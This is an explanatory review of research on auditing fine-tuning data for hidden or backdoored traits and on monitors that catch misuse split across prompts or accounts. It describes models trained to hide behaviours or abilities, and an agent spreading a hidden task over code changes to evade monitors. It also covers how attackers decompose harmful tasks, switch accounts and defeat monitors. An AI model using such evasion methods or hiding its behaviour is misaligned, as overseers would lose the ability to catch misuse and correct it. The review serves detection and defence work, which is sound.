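Extra tools raised the scores of harmful models, but they also raised the scores of some harmless ones. Each row of the table includes only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate allows just one false alarm. If two or three harmless audits score highest, the threshold has to rise above them, and most of the harmful audits then fall below it. This probably explains the 4.2%, since the same tools detected 59.5% when five false alarms were allowed. The 56.2% could also have been quite different if one or two harmless audits had scored differently.

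Some of the high scores for harmless jobs had a real basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, can also weaken refusals. Another harmless dataset taught a model to write insecure code for educational purposes, which somebody could misuse. Other high scores were mistakes. For example, the agent gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information.

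A skilled auditor can jailbreak even a model that nobody has tampered with, so a harmful answer from the trained model doesn't prove that the training data was harmful.

Repeating the audit catches more harmful jobs. When the agent could only read the data and question the models, one audit detected 20.3% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. Detection rose to 50.7% when the team ran ten such audits and had a final auditor review them and investigate further. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would cost less than a tenth as much as the training.

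### Comparing models before and after training

A model's internal activity can change before its answers visibly do. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a detector that uses this by running the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 ordinary prompts and subtracting one model's internal activity from the other's. A sparse autoencoder splits the difference into features, and the detector discards those linked to writing style. The score is the squared size of what remains, and the tester flags a model whose average score is well above that of harmless fine-tuned models.

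Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless advice and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the mixture. CANARY, a detection method, separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A test of the model's answers, which exaggerated the differences between the two models, detected no contamination until 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

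That 7.5% comes from a test with only 30 prompts, so it isn't a general limit on testing answers. At 7.5% contamination, the test found about four harmful answers. If a model gave harmful answers 2% of the time, a 30-prompt test would have a more than even chance of finding none.

The gap between contaminated and clean models' CANARY scores grew surprisingly little, from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.7 at 20%. A measure of harmful training should presumably grow much more when there is 20 times as much harmful data. Parekh found that training on a harmless persona or random tokens produced no signal, but the score might still reflect some other difference between the training runs.

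CANARY's AUROC was lower on another small model, at about 0.82, and on models fine-tuned with LoRA, at 0.82 to 0.86. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.73 for CANARY on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Those tests also used LoRA, which may account for part of the drop.

Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, compares models' parameters, so it doesn't need to run the model being tested. They first train reference models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do harmless tasks. They then measure how closely the change in an unknown model's parameters resembles the change in each kind of reference model. In one test, both models in each pair were trained on the same harmful requests, but one learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE told them apart with an AUROC of 0.988.

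TRACE recognises only the kinds of training in its references. For models with a backdoor, its AUROC was 0.232, so it usually ranked them as safer than harmless models. Adding references with the same kind of backdoor raised the AUROC to 0.721. The harmful data in these tests was openly harmful, so a content classifier could have caught much of it. TRACE is most useful to someone who has a finished model but no access to its training data.

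### Finding a trait that nobody has named

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. The method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The provider fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each dataset and records the change in its parameters, Δⱼ. Each task should change the model differently, but the teacher's trait should push every copy in much the same direction.

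Averaging the changes isn't enough, because useful skills also survive the average and are usually larger than the trait. What distinguishes the trait is its consistency. For any direction v in the space of parameters, the method considers how far each change points along v, and calculates the mean and variance of that amount across datasets. If the directions vary independently, the estimate gives each one a weight of

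mean / variance

Suppose the changes along the trait direction have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the changes along a skill direction have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Direction | Mean | Variance | Mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Skill | 5 | 16 | 0.31 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, by 5 to 1. After dividing by the variance, the estimate points towards the trait by 80 to 1. The full formula also allows for directions that vary together:

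û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets.

Egan and colleagues prove that û is close to the trait direction under three assumptions:

- Every dataset transmits the trait, and does so more consistently than it transmits any skill.
- Datasets that teach more of a skill don't also transmit more of the trait.
- The effects specific to each task mostly cancel out when averaged.

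They argue that a failure of the first assumption would be fairly harmless, because a trait that transfers erratically is unlikely to appear reliably in the student. That seems too optimistic, since a trait that appears only in medical conversations, for example, could be inconsistent across datasets and still do serious damage. They do list traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, as a subject for future work.

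The formula always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no worrying trait. The direction might reflect only a consistent formatting habit, so someone has to change the model along it and observe the results to find out what it does.

The team tested this only with animal preferences. They used a system prompt to give a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a favourite animal and had it write data for ten tasks, including number sequences, code, lists of minerals and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the trait direction from the other nine. Removing the right amount of that direction eliminated the preference without harming performance on any task they evaluated.

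Subtracting several times too much made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An auditor could use this to identify the hidden trait without a list of animals to check, although still larger changes produced gibberish.

These conditions were favourable because the teacher had the same system prompt for every task and all the students used small LoRA adapters. With nine datasets, the theorem also allows for at most seven independent directions of shared skill, and a developer might want a student to learn far more than that from its teacher.

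### Putting a learned effect into words

Another approach is to search for a system prompt that would have the same effect as training on the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* does this with SALVE, which doesn't change the model's parameters and so doesn't train a student.

The idea rests on relative entropy. If a teacher wrote the data with a system prompt s*, then the average loss of the same model with a candidate prompt s is

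loss(s) = constant + relative entropy between the responses under s* and those under s

The second term is zero when s is the original prompt and positive for any prompt that produces different responses. So in theory, the prompt that fits the data best is the one that produced it, even if every response is a list of numbers.

SALVE can't try every possible prompt, so it starts with 128 vectors in place of the system prompt. It adjusts these vectors to make the data as probable as possible, then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. Because the first answer is often generic, SALVE builds the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates 64 candidates, tests them on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

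The researchers ran SALVE 20 times on number sequences from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the resulting prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The best earlier method named the animal in 7 of 20 runs, and the other seven methods never did.

SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had little effect on students trained in the usual way. When the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the concentration where students began to change. It was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by changing its internal activity instead of prompting it. A short text may not be able to express everything that training can do to a model.

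The researchers also tried it on real preference data that they had selected to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that clearly reflected the trait, while random preference data almost always produced generic prompts. But the prompts can include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about never saying anything negative.

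Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead train models to describe what they have learned. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a known habit, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own habit. The adapter also works on new fine-tuned copies of the same model, so it can be built once and reused in many audits.

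The team tested the adapter on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit to them. An investigating agent identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The test doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

Another test suggests that false alarms could be common. With the adapter attached, two models that deliberately hid their abilities described doing this in 33.0% of responses, but models with other hidden behaviours also described hiding their abilities in 15.8%.

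### Tracing an effect back to its examples

Once a provider knows that a dataset has a harmful effect, it may want to remove the examples responsible. Influence functions estimate how a behaviour would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. In the form that Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use, the influence of an example z is

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

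Here ∇φ is the direction in which the behaviour grows fastest, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on the example. H describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset rises when the parameters move in each direction. Where it rises sharply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far, so one more example has little effect.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the behaviour grows equally with both. Example A pushes only the first parameter, and example B pushes only the second, equally hard. If the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter, B has ten times the influence of A. A simple comparison of gradients would rate the two examples as equal.

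For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. They check the resulting scores by retraining without the highest-ranked examples, and *Concept Influence* (2026) tests its rankings the same way.

Paulo and colleagues trained models on different subsets of 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A model trained on the full set gave misaligned answers to 45% of test questions. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores clearly contain information, but the examples left after removing the most influential 20% still caused most of the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples made a model about as misaligned as training on all of them.

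Subliminal learning is a harder test because reading the examples doesn't reveal which ones matter. Weckbecker and colleagues compared three ways of estimating influence on three models, with three favourite animals for each model. They removed either whole number sequences or single tokens, which they excluded from the training signal. Removing single tokens generally worked better, probably because the important tokens are scattered across many examples.

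Suppose three of an example's 30 tokens have a true influence of 1 and the rest have none. If each token's estimated score also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the three tokens raise the example's average score by only 0.1, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Ranking whole examples therefore loses much of the signal, and deleting an example also discards its 27 harmless tokens.

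There were exceptions. In one Qwen model that preferred dogs, removing the top-ranked tokens reduced the preference faster at first, but removing enough whole examples pushed it lower. The same method worked less well on that model's preference for elephants. With whole examples, even the best influence estimate was no better than chance for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. In some cases, tokens that should have weakened the preference strengthened it about as much as the highest-ranked tokens did.

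Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences. The approximations may work better for some models than for others, and influence also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model helped somewhat to filter data for another, but worked best for the model that produced them.

Each of these influence scores has to be calculated for a specific behaviour. To calculate them for a love of dogs, Weckbecker and colleagues needed responses that mentioned dogs. A provider that doesn't know what a dataset teaches would first have to discover the trait another way.

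### Is it worth a training run?

A company that sells fine-tuning can audit the trained model before releasing it, and the customer has already paid for the training run. Training and testing a full-sized model on each source would be far too expensive for a developer choosing among thousands of sources of pretraining data. STIFLE needs several runs to find one trait, and Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filter they tested to average out random variation.

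Training a small model first would take much less compute, and it could reveal problems with data like the collection from Ye and colleagues, whose side effects mostly carried over to other models. But it could miss the effects of number lists or outdated bird names, which depend more on which model is trained on them.

Even a full-sized copy can pass if the tests leave out the harmful behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that finds a poisoned task by comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, but it relies on that task being on the auditor's list. Hidden triggers are harder to find, because a model that misbehaves only after a particular string will pass every test that doesn't include that string. Egler and colleagues' agent found one such string by reading the training file, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do that.

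## How can a harmful task split over many prompts be recognised in one account?

A provider can recognise a harmful task split over many prompts by judging each new request together with the account's earlier ones. In experiments, monitors that do this catch more misuse than monitors that read one message at a time. But they also flag people who have good reasons for asking the same questions, and they require storing what users write.

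### Why one request is not enough

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a real example of decomposition, in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Each request looked harmless because many honest applicants also ask for help with cover letters and interview questions.

Even a better classifier can't tell harmful users from innocent ones by a single request, because the request is the same whoever sends it. Suppose a provider has a million users, ten of whom are working on a harmful task that takes five ordinary requests. If 1% of the other users make any given one of those requests, about 10,000 innocent people make the first one, and only about one in 1,000 flags on it would be correct. But if innocent users make each request independently, only one in ten billion would make all five, so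 the full set would be nearly conclusive even though each request alone is almost no evidence.

Splitting up a harmful task can give a misuser substantial help. Brown and colleagues collected 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse to answer. GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers to the parts, the figure was 45.3%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses.

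### Three ways to keep a record

The simplest stateful monitor reads the whole conversation so far whenever a new message arrives. If the user opens a new conversation, the monitor no longer sees the steps taken in earlier ones.

A monitor can instead read an account's last k requests across conversations. The monitor's model has to read them all at once, which limits k. In Brown and colleagues' tests, k was below 100.

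A ranked buffer also covers a single account, but it keeps the m requests that a per-item classifier scored as most suspicious, however old they are. A second model then checks whether the requests in the buffer form a pattern.

Suppose an account makes four requests that are parts of one harmful task, with five harmless requests after each. The classifier scores the four requests between 0.3 and 0.5, too low to block, and scores every harmless request below 0.2. The table shows how many of the four each monitor can read if k and m are both five.

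| Total requests so far | Task requests so far | In the last five | In the five most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 19 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Harmless requests push the earlier steps of the task out of the fixed window, so it never contains more than one step. The buffer keeps all four steps, because a harmless request can replace one only if it scores higher.

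Real classifiers rank requests less reliably than this. The best one in Brown and colleagues' tests had an AUROC of 0.76 on single requests, so a random harmless request outranked a random harmful one 24% of the time. Among 400 harmless requests, an average of 96 would rank above a given harmful one, so a buffer of 30 would often leave it out. The buffer can combine weak evidence from many requests, but it shares some of the weakness of per-item filters, because a request with no visible evidence of harm may never get in.

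### What the ranked buffer achieved

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on parts of the biology questions that models refuse, mixed with parts of questions on similar subjects that models almost always answer. The harmless requests therefore resembled the harmful ones much more than most ordinary traffic would.

On single requests, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.60, not much better than chance. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised that to 0.76. The simulated accounts then had 10 to 400 requests each, and the buffer held up to 30 of them. With the trained Llama Guard as the final judge, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Finding a connection between 30 requests probably takes more reasoning than classifying one.

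The buffer adds little overhead, since it stores a few requests and needs one extra model call. But false positives still rose considerably when harmful requests made up a smaller share of an account's history. The design also assumes that each person keeps one stable account, which a determined misuser may not do.

### Keeping a list of components

A provider can also record what an account has obtained, rather than how suspicious its requests looked. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had experts divide each harmful task into its necessary components. After every session, a model reads the AI's outputs and marks which components they contain. The monitor adds these components to a permanent list for the account and flags the account when the list covers a large enough share of any task.

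Suppose a task has five components. One session supplies the first and third, another supplies the third again, and a later one supplies the fourth:

10100 or 00100 or 00010 = 10110

The account now has three of the five. Harmless sessions add nothing, and neither does the repeated component.

Isak and Dressman compared this list with a check of each session alone and with a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages. All three used the same AI model on 336 simulated histories.

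| Monitor | Share of attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| List of components | 75.0% | about 95% |

Keeping a record clearly helped, but the comparison somewhat overstates how much. If half of the histories were attacks, the false positive rates were about 2% for single sessions and 4% for the buffer and the list, so part of the improvement came from flagging more readily. The list caught only about five more attacks than the buffer.

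Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the monitors, unlike in Brown and colleagues' test. Some of the harmless sessions here came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are probably easier to rank below the harmful ones.

Repetition affected the buffer more than the list, because near-identical messages can take up several places in the buffer. In a test on 100 attacks, the buffer caught 59% with no repetition and 43% with the most repetition, while the list caught 73% and 66%. A provider could reduce this problem by storing only one message from each group of similar ones.

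The list's main limitation is that it covers only tasks an expert has already thought of and divided up. A buffer works without such a list, so a provider might reasonably use both.

### Reading the whole conversation

In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight monitor that reads all of a user's requests so far in a conversation. According to Pramod and colleagues, the monitor estimates the probability of harmful intent after each request and stops the conversation if it crosses a threshold. In the original tests of ten models, a small model with a well-designed prompt did better than reasoning models and cost much less. Harmless requests scattered among the harmful ones made the harmful task harder to recognise.

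Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless request sequences from that work and turned them into conversations with an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email and a web browser. The harmful sequences had between 3 and 13 requests. Another AI model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its actions.

Nine AI models were each tested as monitors in two ways, reading either the conversation so far or only the current message. All nine had a higher AUROC when they read the conversation so far, by 0.033 to 0.089. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.968 with the conversation so far and 0.904 with only the current message.

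Part of the gap may also arise because the single-message monitor rated the agent's latest action, while the cumulative one rated the overall intention behind the tasks. But a cumulative monitor that rated only the latest action still outperformed the single-message monitor on every model, by 0.023 to 0.066, so most of the advantage seems to come from access to the history.

The single-message monitors did far better here than Llama Guard did in Brown and colleagues' test, probably because the single-message monitors read what the agent did. An agent that logs in with a stolen password does something visibly harmful, even if every request from the user sounded innocent. Someone who collects information and combines it elsewhere may leave no visibly harmful message.

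Pramod and colleagues also tested nine versions of the 2025 monitor's prompt. On one model, Gemma 4, the versions with worked examples gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep false positives within the 10% limit. The plain version could meet that limit and caught 94% of harmful conversations. Asking the monitor to reason step by step raised the AUROC on Gemma by at most 0.036 and produced at least 49 times as much output. It lowered the AUROC slightly on Qwen3.6. A prompt that works well for one monitor model evidently needs retesting on another.

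A longer history isn't always enough to reveal a split task. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that just had more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious steps caught it.

### How early should a monitor flag a task?

A flag that comes after the last step is useful for banning an account, but by then the user already has the answers. Flagging the first step prevents more harm, but at that point there is hardly any evidence to distinguish the user from an innocent one.

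Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues counted any flag as a success if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor could get full credit for flagging the very first request. Pramod and colleagues instead defined a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The window had a median length of ten messages. These are the results for Gemma 4 at a false positive rate of no more than 10%:

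| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The current message | 78% | 33% |
| The intention behind the whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the mistimed flags came too early. The overall-intention monitor looks especially bad because it often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores for the agent's messages raises its figure from 17% to 41%. The figures in the last column are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best threshold after seeing the results.

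The team examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were for preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message that the agent hadn't yet sent. Flagging such a draft seems reasonable, but stopping the whole conversation might not be if the evidence is weaker. A provider could monitor more closely after early signs and refuse only at later steps.

### People with legitimate reasons

A person's interests are usually related, but the earlier calculation assumed that innocent users' requests are not. Suppose 500 of the million users are students or professionals who make all five requests for their work. A monitor that flagged every account with the full set would flag 510 accounts, and only the ten harmful ones, about 2%, would be flagged correctly. Adding more requests to the set wouldn't help if the students and professionals make those too.

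Users' stated reasons for their requests are hard to rely on, because someone misusing the AI can claim to be a student. Isak and Dressman's monitor avoids this problem by using only the AI's outputs, but this also excludes honest explanations.

Ranked buffers can also be unfair to heavy users. If 1% of a biologist's harmless requests look suspicious, about one of the first 100 will enter the buffer. After 10,000 requests, about 100 will have looked suspicious, enough to fill all 30 places. The provider should compare such an account with others that have made a similar number of requests, rather than with a typical one.

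The false positive rates in these studies are too high for automatic bans, given how rare serious misuse is. When Pramod and colleagues considered a false positive limit of 2% instead of 10%, five of six combinations of monitor and type of attack on Gemma had no workable threshold.

Refusals cause another kind of false flag. The team altered copies of the harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On nine models, the monitor of overall intention still flagged 82% to 99% of them, and it usually treated the refusal as strong evidence of harm. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider might still want to know about the attempt. But models sometimes refuse legitimate requests, and a monitor that treats refusals as evidence of harm would count the model's mistake against the user.

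Even a low error rate can affect many people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. If 1% of those bans were mistakes, they would have affected 114,000 accounts. The total covers many kinds of violation, and decomposition may account for very few of the bans.

### What providers keep, and for how long

The histories these monitors need can include medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets. Many business customers have therefore had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers.

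Anthropic restricted this option on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now keeps prompts and outputs for its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic staff can't read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log records each access.

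These are the periods that OpenAI and Anthropic publish:

| Service | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer interface, by default | Monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and preventing harm |
| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days, and longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
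| Anthropic's business products with saved chats | Chats that the user has deleted | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic accounts with flagged chats | Prompts and answers from the flagged chats | Up to 2 years |
| The same accounts | Safety scores | Up to 7 years |

A false flag can affect privacy as well as access, because it can extend storage of a private conversation from weeks to years.

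Both companies have since developed ways to monitor histories they don't hold. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in encrypted storage to which only the customer has the keys. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a problem but not the text, and a customer can choose to share more in order to appeal. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

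Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. Automated monitors analyse a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer's staff for review. The customer can store this traffic in its own cloud account. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported on 25 November that the system had entered public beta. During the rollout, some eligible customers can temporarily use several of the covered models with zero data retention.

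Review by the customer should help identify false flags, because a hospital or bank knows what its employees are supposed to be doing. It should also work well against a rogue employee or a thief with stolen credentials, but less well if the people who receive the flags are the ones misusing the model.

A 30-day record also never contains more than about a third of a task spread evenly over three months. A list of components could cover a longer period without storing the conversations, since it needs only a few marks per account. That would be much less intrusive than keeping every prompt for a year, but a mark that wrongly links someone to a weapons project could still do serious damage if it leaked.

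## What can a provider detect when the prompts come from many accounts?

When a harmful operation uses many accounts, a provider can sometimes recognise it by what the accounts share. They may use the same payment card, send requests at the same times, or ask for the same unusual things. Signals like these have exposed real operations, but ordinary users also share cards, schedules and interests. In experiments, monitors also performed much worse when harmful accounts were a small fraction of the total.

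### Two cases from Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered the operation mentioned earlier, in which attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into the computer systems of thirty targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports that a handful of the attempts succeeded. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

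Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it went on for so long. The company then concluded from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, because the operation sustained several requests per second, far more than people could send by hand. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The report doesn't include the evidence that connected one account to another.

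The second case involved distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic found other companies distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account.

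| Company Anthropic holds responsible | Exchanges | Signals that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

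The prompts could look ordinary. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Plenty of honest customers might send that request, and nothing in it would justify blocking it with a filter that scores prompts one at a time. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

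### Links through payment and network data

The most direct way to connect accounts is to look for details they share, such as a payment card or a network address. A provider can link each pair of accounts that share a detail, then review each connected group.

The difficulty is that there are so many pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one operator controls 1,000 of the accounts, only about 500,000 pairs, or one in a million, consist of two accounts that both belong to that operator. Suppose some detail matches in half of those pairs. How useful it is depends on how often it also matches in other pairs:

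| How often other pairs match | Operator's pairs that match | Other pairs that match | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 50 million | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 250,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

A shared network address is weak evidence that two accounts are connected if a whole university uses it, while a shared private payment card is much stronger evidence. Two weak details can be strong evidence together. If each detail matches in one of every 10,000 pairs of unrelated accounts, and the matches are independent, both will match in only one of every 100 million pairs. But colleagues often share both an office network and a company card, so the matches may not be independent. A single wrong link can also merge two unrelated groups of accounts.

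A provider can also easily lose the payment and network links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, which the company attributes to Alibaba. The operators had obscured where the accounts' traffic and payments came from. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. But the operators had inserted the same prompt into every request, and Khilar notes that this linked the accounts.

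One provider may also have only part of the evidence. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn in a joint advisory that Chinese AI companies spread their distillation campaigns over several providers, and that some intermediaries automatically obscure information about users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a campaign against the company's own models that began by early July 2026. Providers can therefore learn from each other's evidence, and Anthropic credits industry partners with confirming some of its attributions.

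Even a correct link between accounts doesn't always identify a single person. Anthropic investigated an account that somebody had used to draft a grant application for research on pox viruses. The account belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated the account's prompts as one person's history would have mixed the customers' work together.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

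When payment and network data don't connect the accounts, the requests themselves might. The online stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 groups requests by content, whichever account they come from. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score it.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed it.** An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.
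3. **Assign it to a cluster.** The monitor compares the vector with the centre of every existing cluster and adds the request to the closest one. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
4. **Add up the highest scores.** Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the k highest scores and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. It also requires k earlier requests to exceed a minimum score individually.
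5. **Escalate.** If the cluster meets both conditions, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, from any account, and decides whether to allow it.

A request can also go straight to the last step if its own score is high but not quite high enough for outright refusal.

Suppose k is 4, the threshold for the total is 1.6, and a per-item filter blocks any request that scores at least 0.8. Four accounts send related requests that score 0.45, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.4. The filter blocks none of them, so a count of its flags stays at zero. But the scores add up to 1.7, so the language model reviews the four requests together.

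Clustering also keeps the number of comparisons manageable. If a million earlier conversations form 5,000 clusters, the monitor compares each new request with 5,000 clusters instead of a million conversations. Only escalated requests wait for the second language model, and in Brown and colleagues' tests, the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

### Earlier detection, but many refusals

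The team tested the monitor on simulated traffic. They used cybersecurity exercises as a harmless stand-in for real attacks and told the monitor to treat them as forbidden. One AI model split each exercise into parts and gave the parts to other agents, none of which had the full task. The team then hid these conversations among harmless ones from coding and web-browsing agents.

The table compares the clustering monitor with a standard monitor that scores each conversation separately. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of the attack's harmful requests.

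| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure counts a missed attack as caught at the very end, so some of the improvement comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

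Brown and colleagues report that the clustering monitor's advantage over the standard monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows. The results in the table come from different false positive rates, so they don't show the narrowing clearly, but they do show that the clustering monitor performs worse with more harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 87.2% of attacks while refusing about 3% of harmless conversations. With 100, it caught 85% while refusing 4.3%.

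One likely reason is that large clusters can reach the threshold by chance. Suppose the threshold is 1.6, as in the example, and 1% of harmless requests score at least 0.4. A cluster of 20 harmless requests will usually contain none of these. A cluster of 1,000 will contain about ten, and any four of them are enough to trigger a review.

A real provider would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Even the lowest refusal rate in the table, 1.47%, is about 29 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its live classifiers. At these settings, the monitor would be better for choosing cases for further review than for refusing requests automatically.

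Six testers also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that the monitor sometimes put related requests in neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters and ranks what it keeps in memory.

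The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. People looking for a jailbreak tend to try variations of the same idea, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

### Looking for accounts that move together

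Khilar looked for groups of accounts whose interests shift in the same direction. The study used real consumer chat logs, with about a million messages for development and 17 later weeks held back for a single final test. Khilar added simulated distillation campaigns, each with 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or about 33 per account, which is no more than a typical user in the study sent.

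Each week, the monitor summarises what every account asked about and subtracts what ordinary users asked about in the previous four weeks. The result for each account is a vector that describes how its interests differ from the norm. The most robust version of the monitor ignores how long these vectors are and compares only their directions. For two accounts with vectors u and v, it uses the cosine

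cos(u, v) = u · v / ( |u| |v| )

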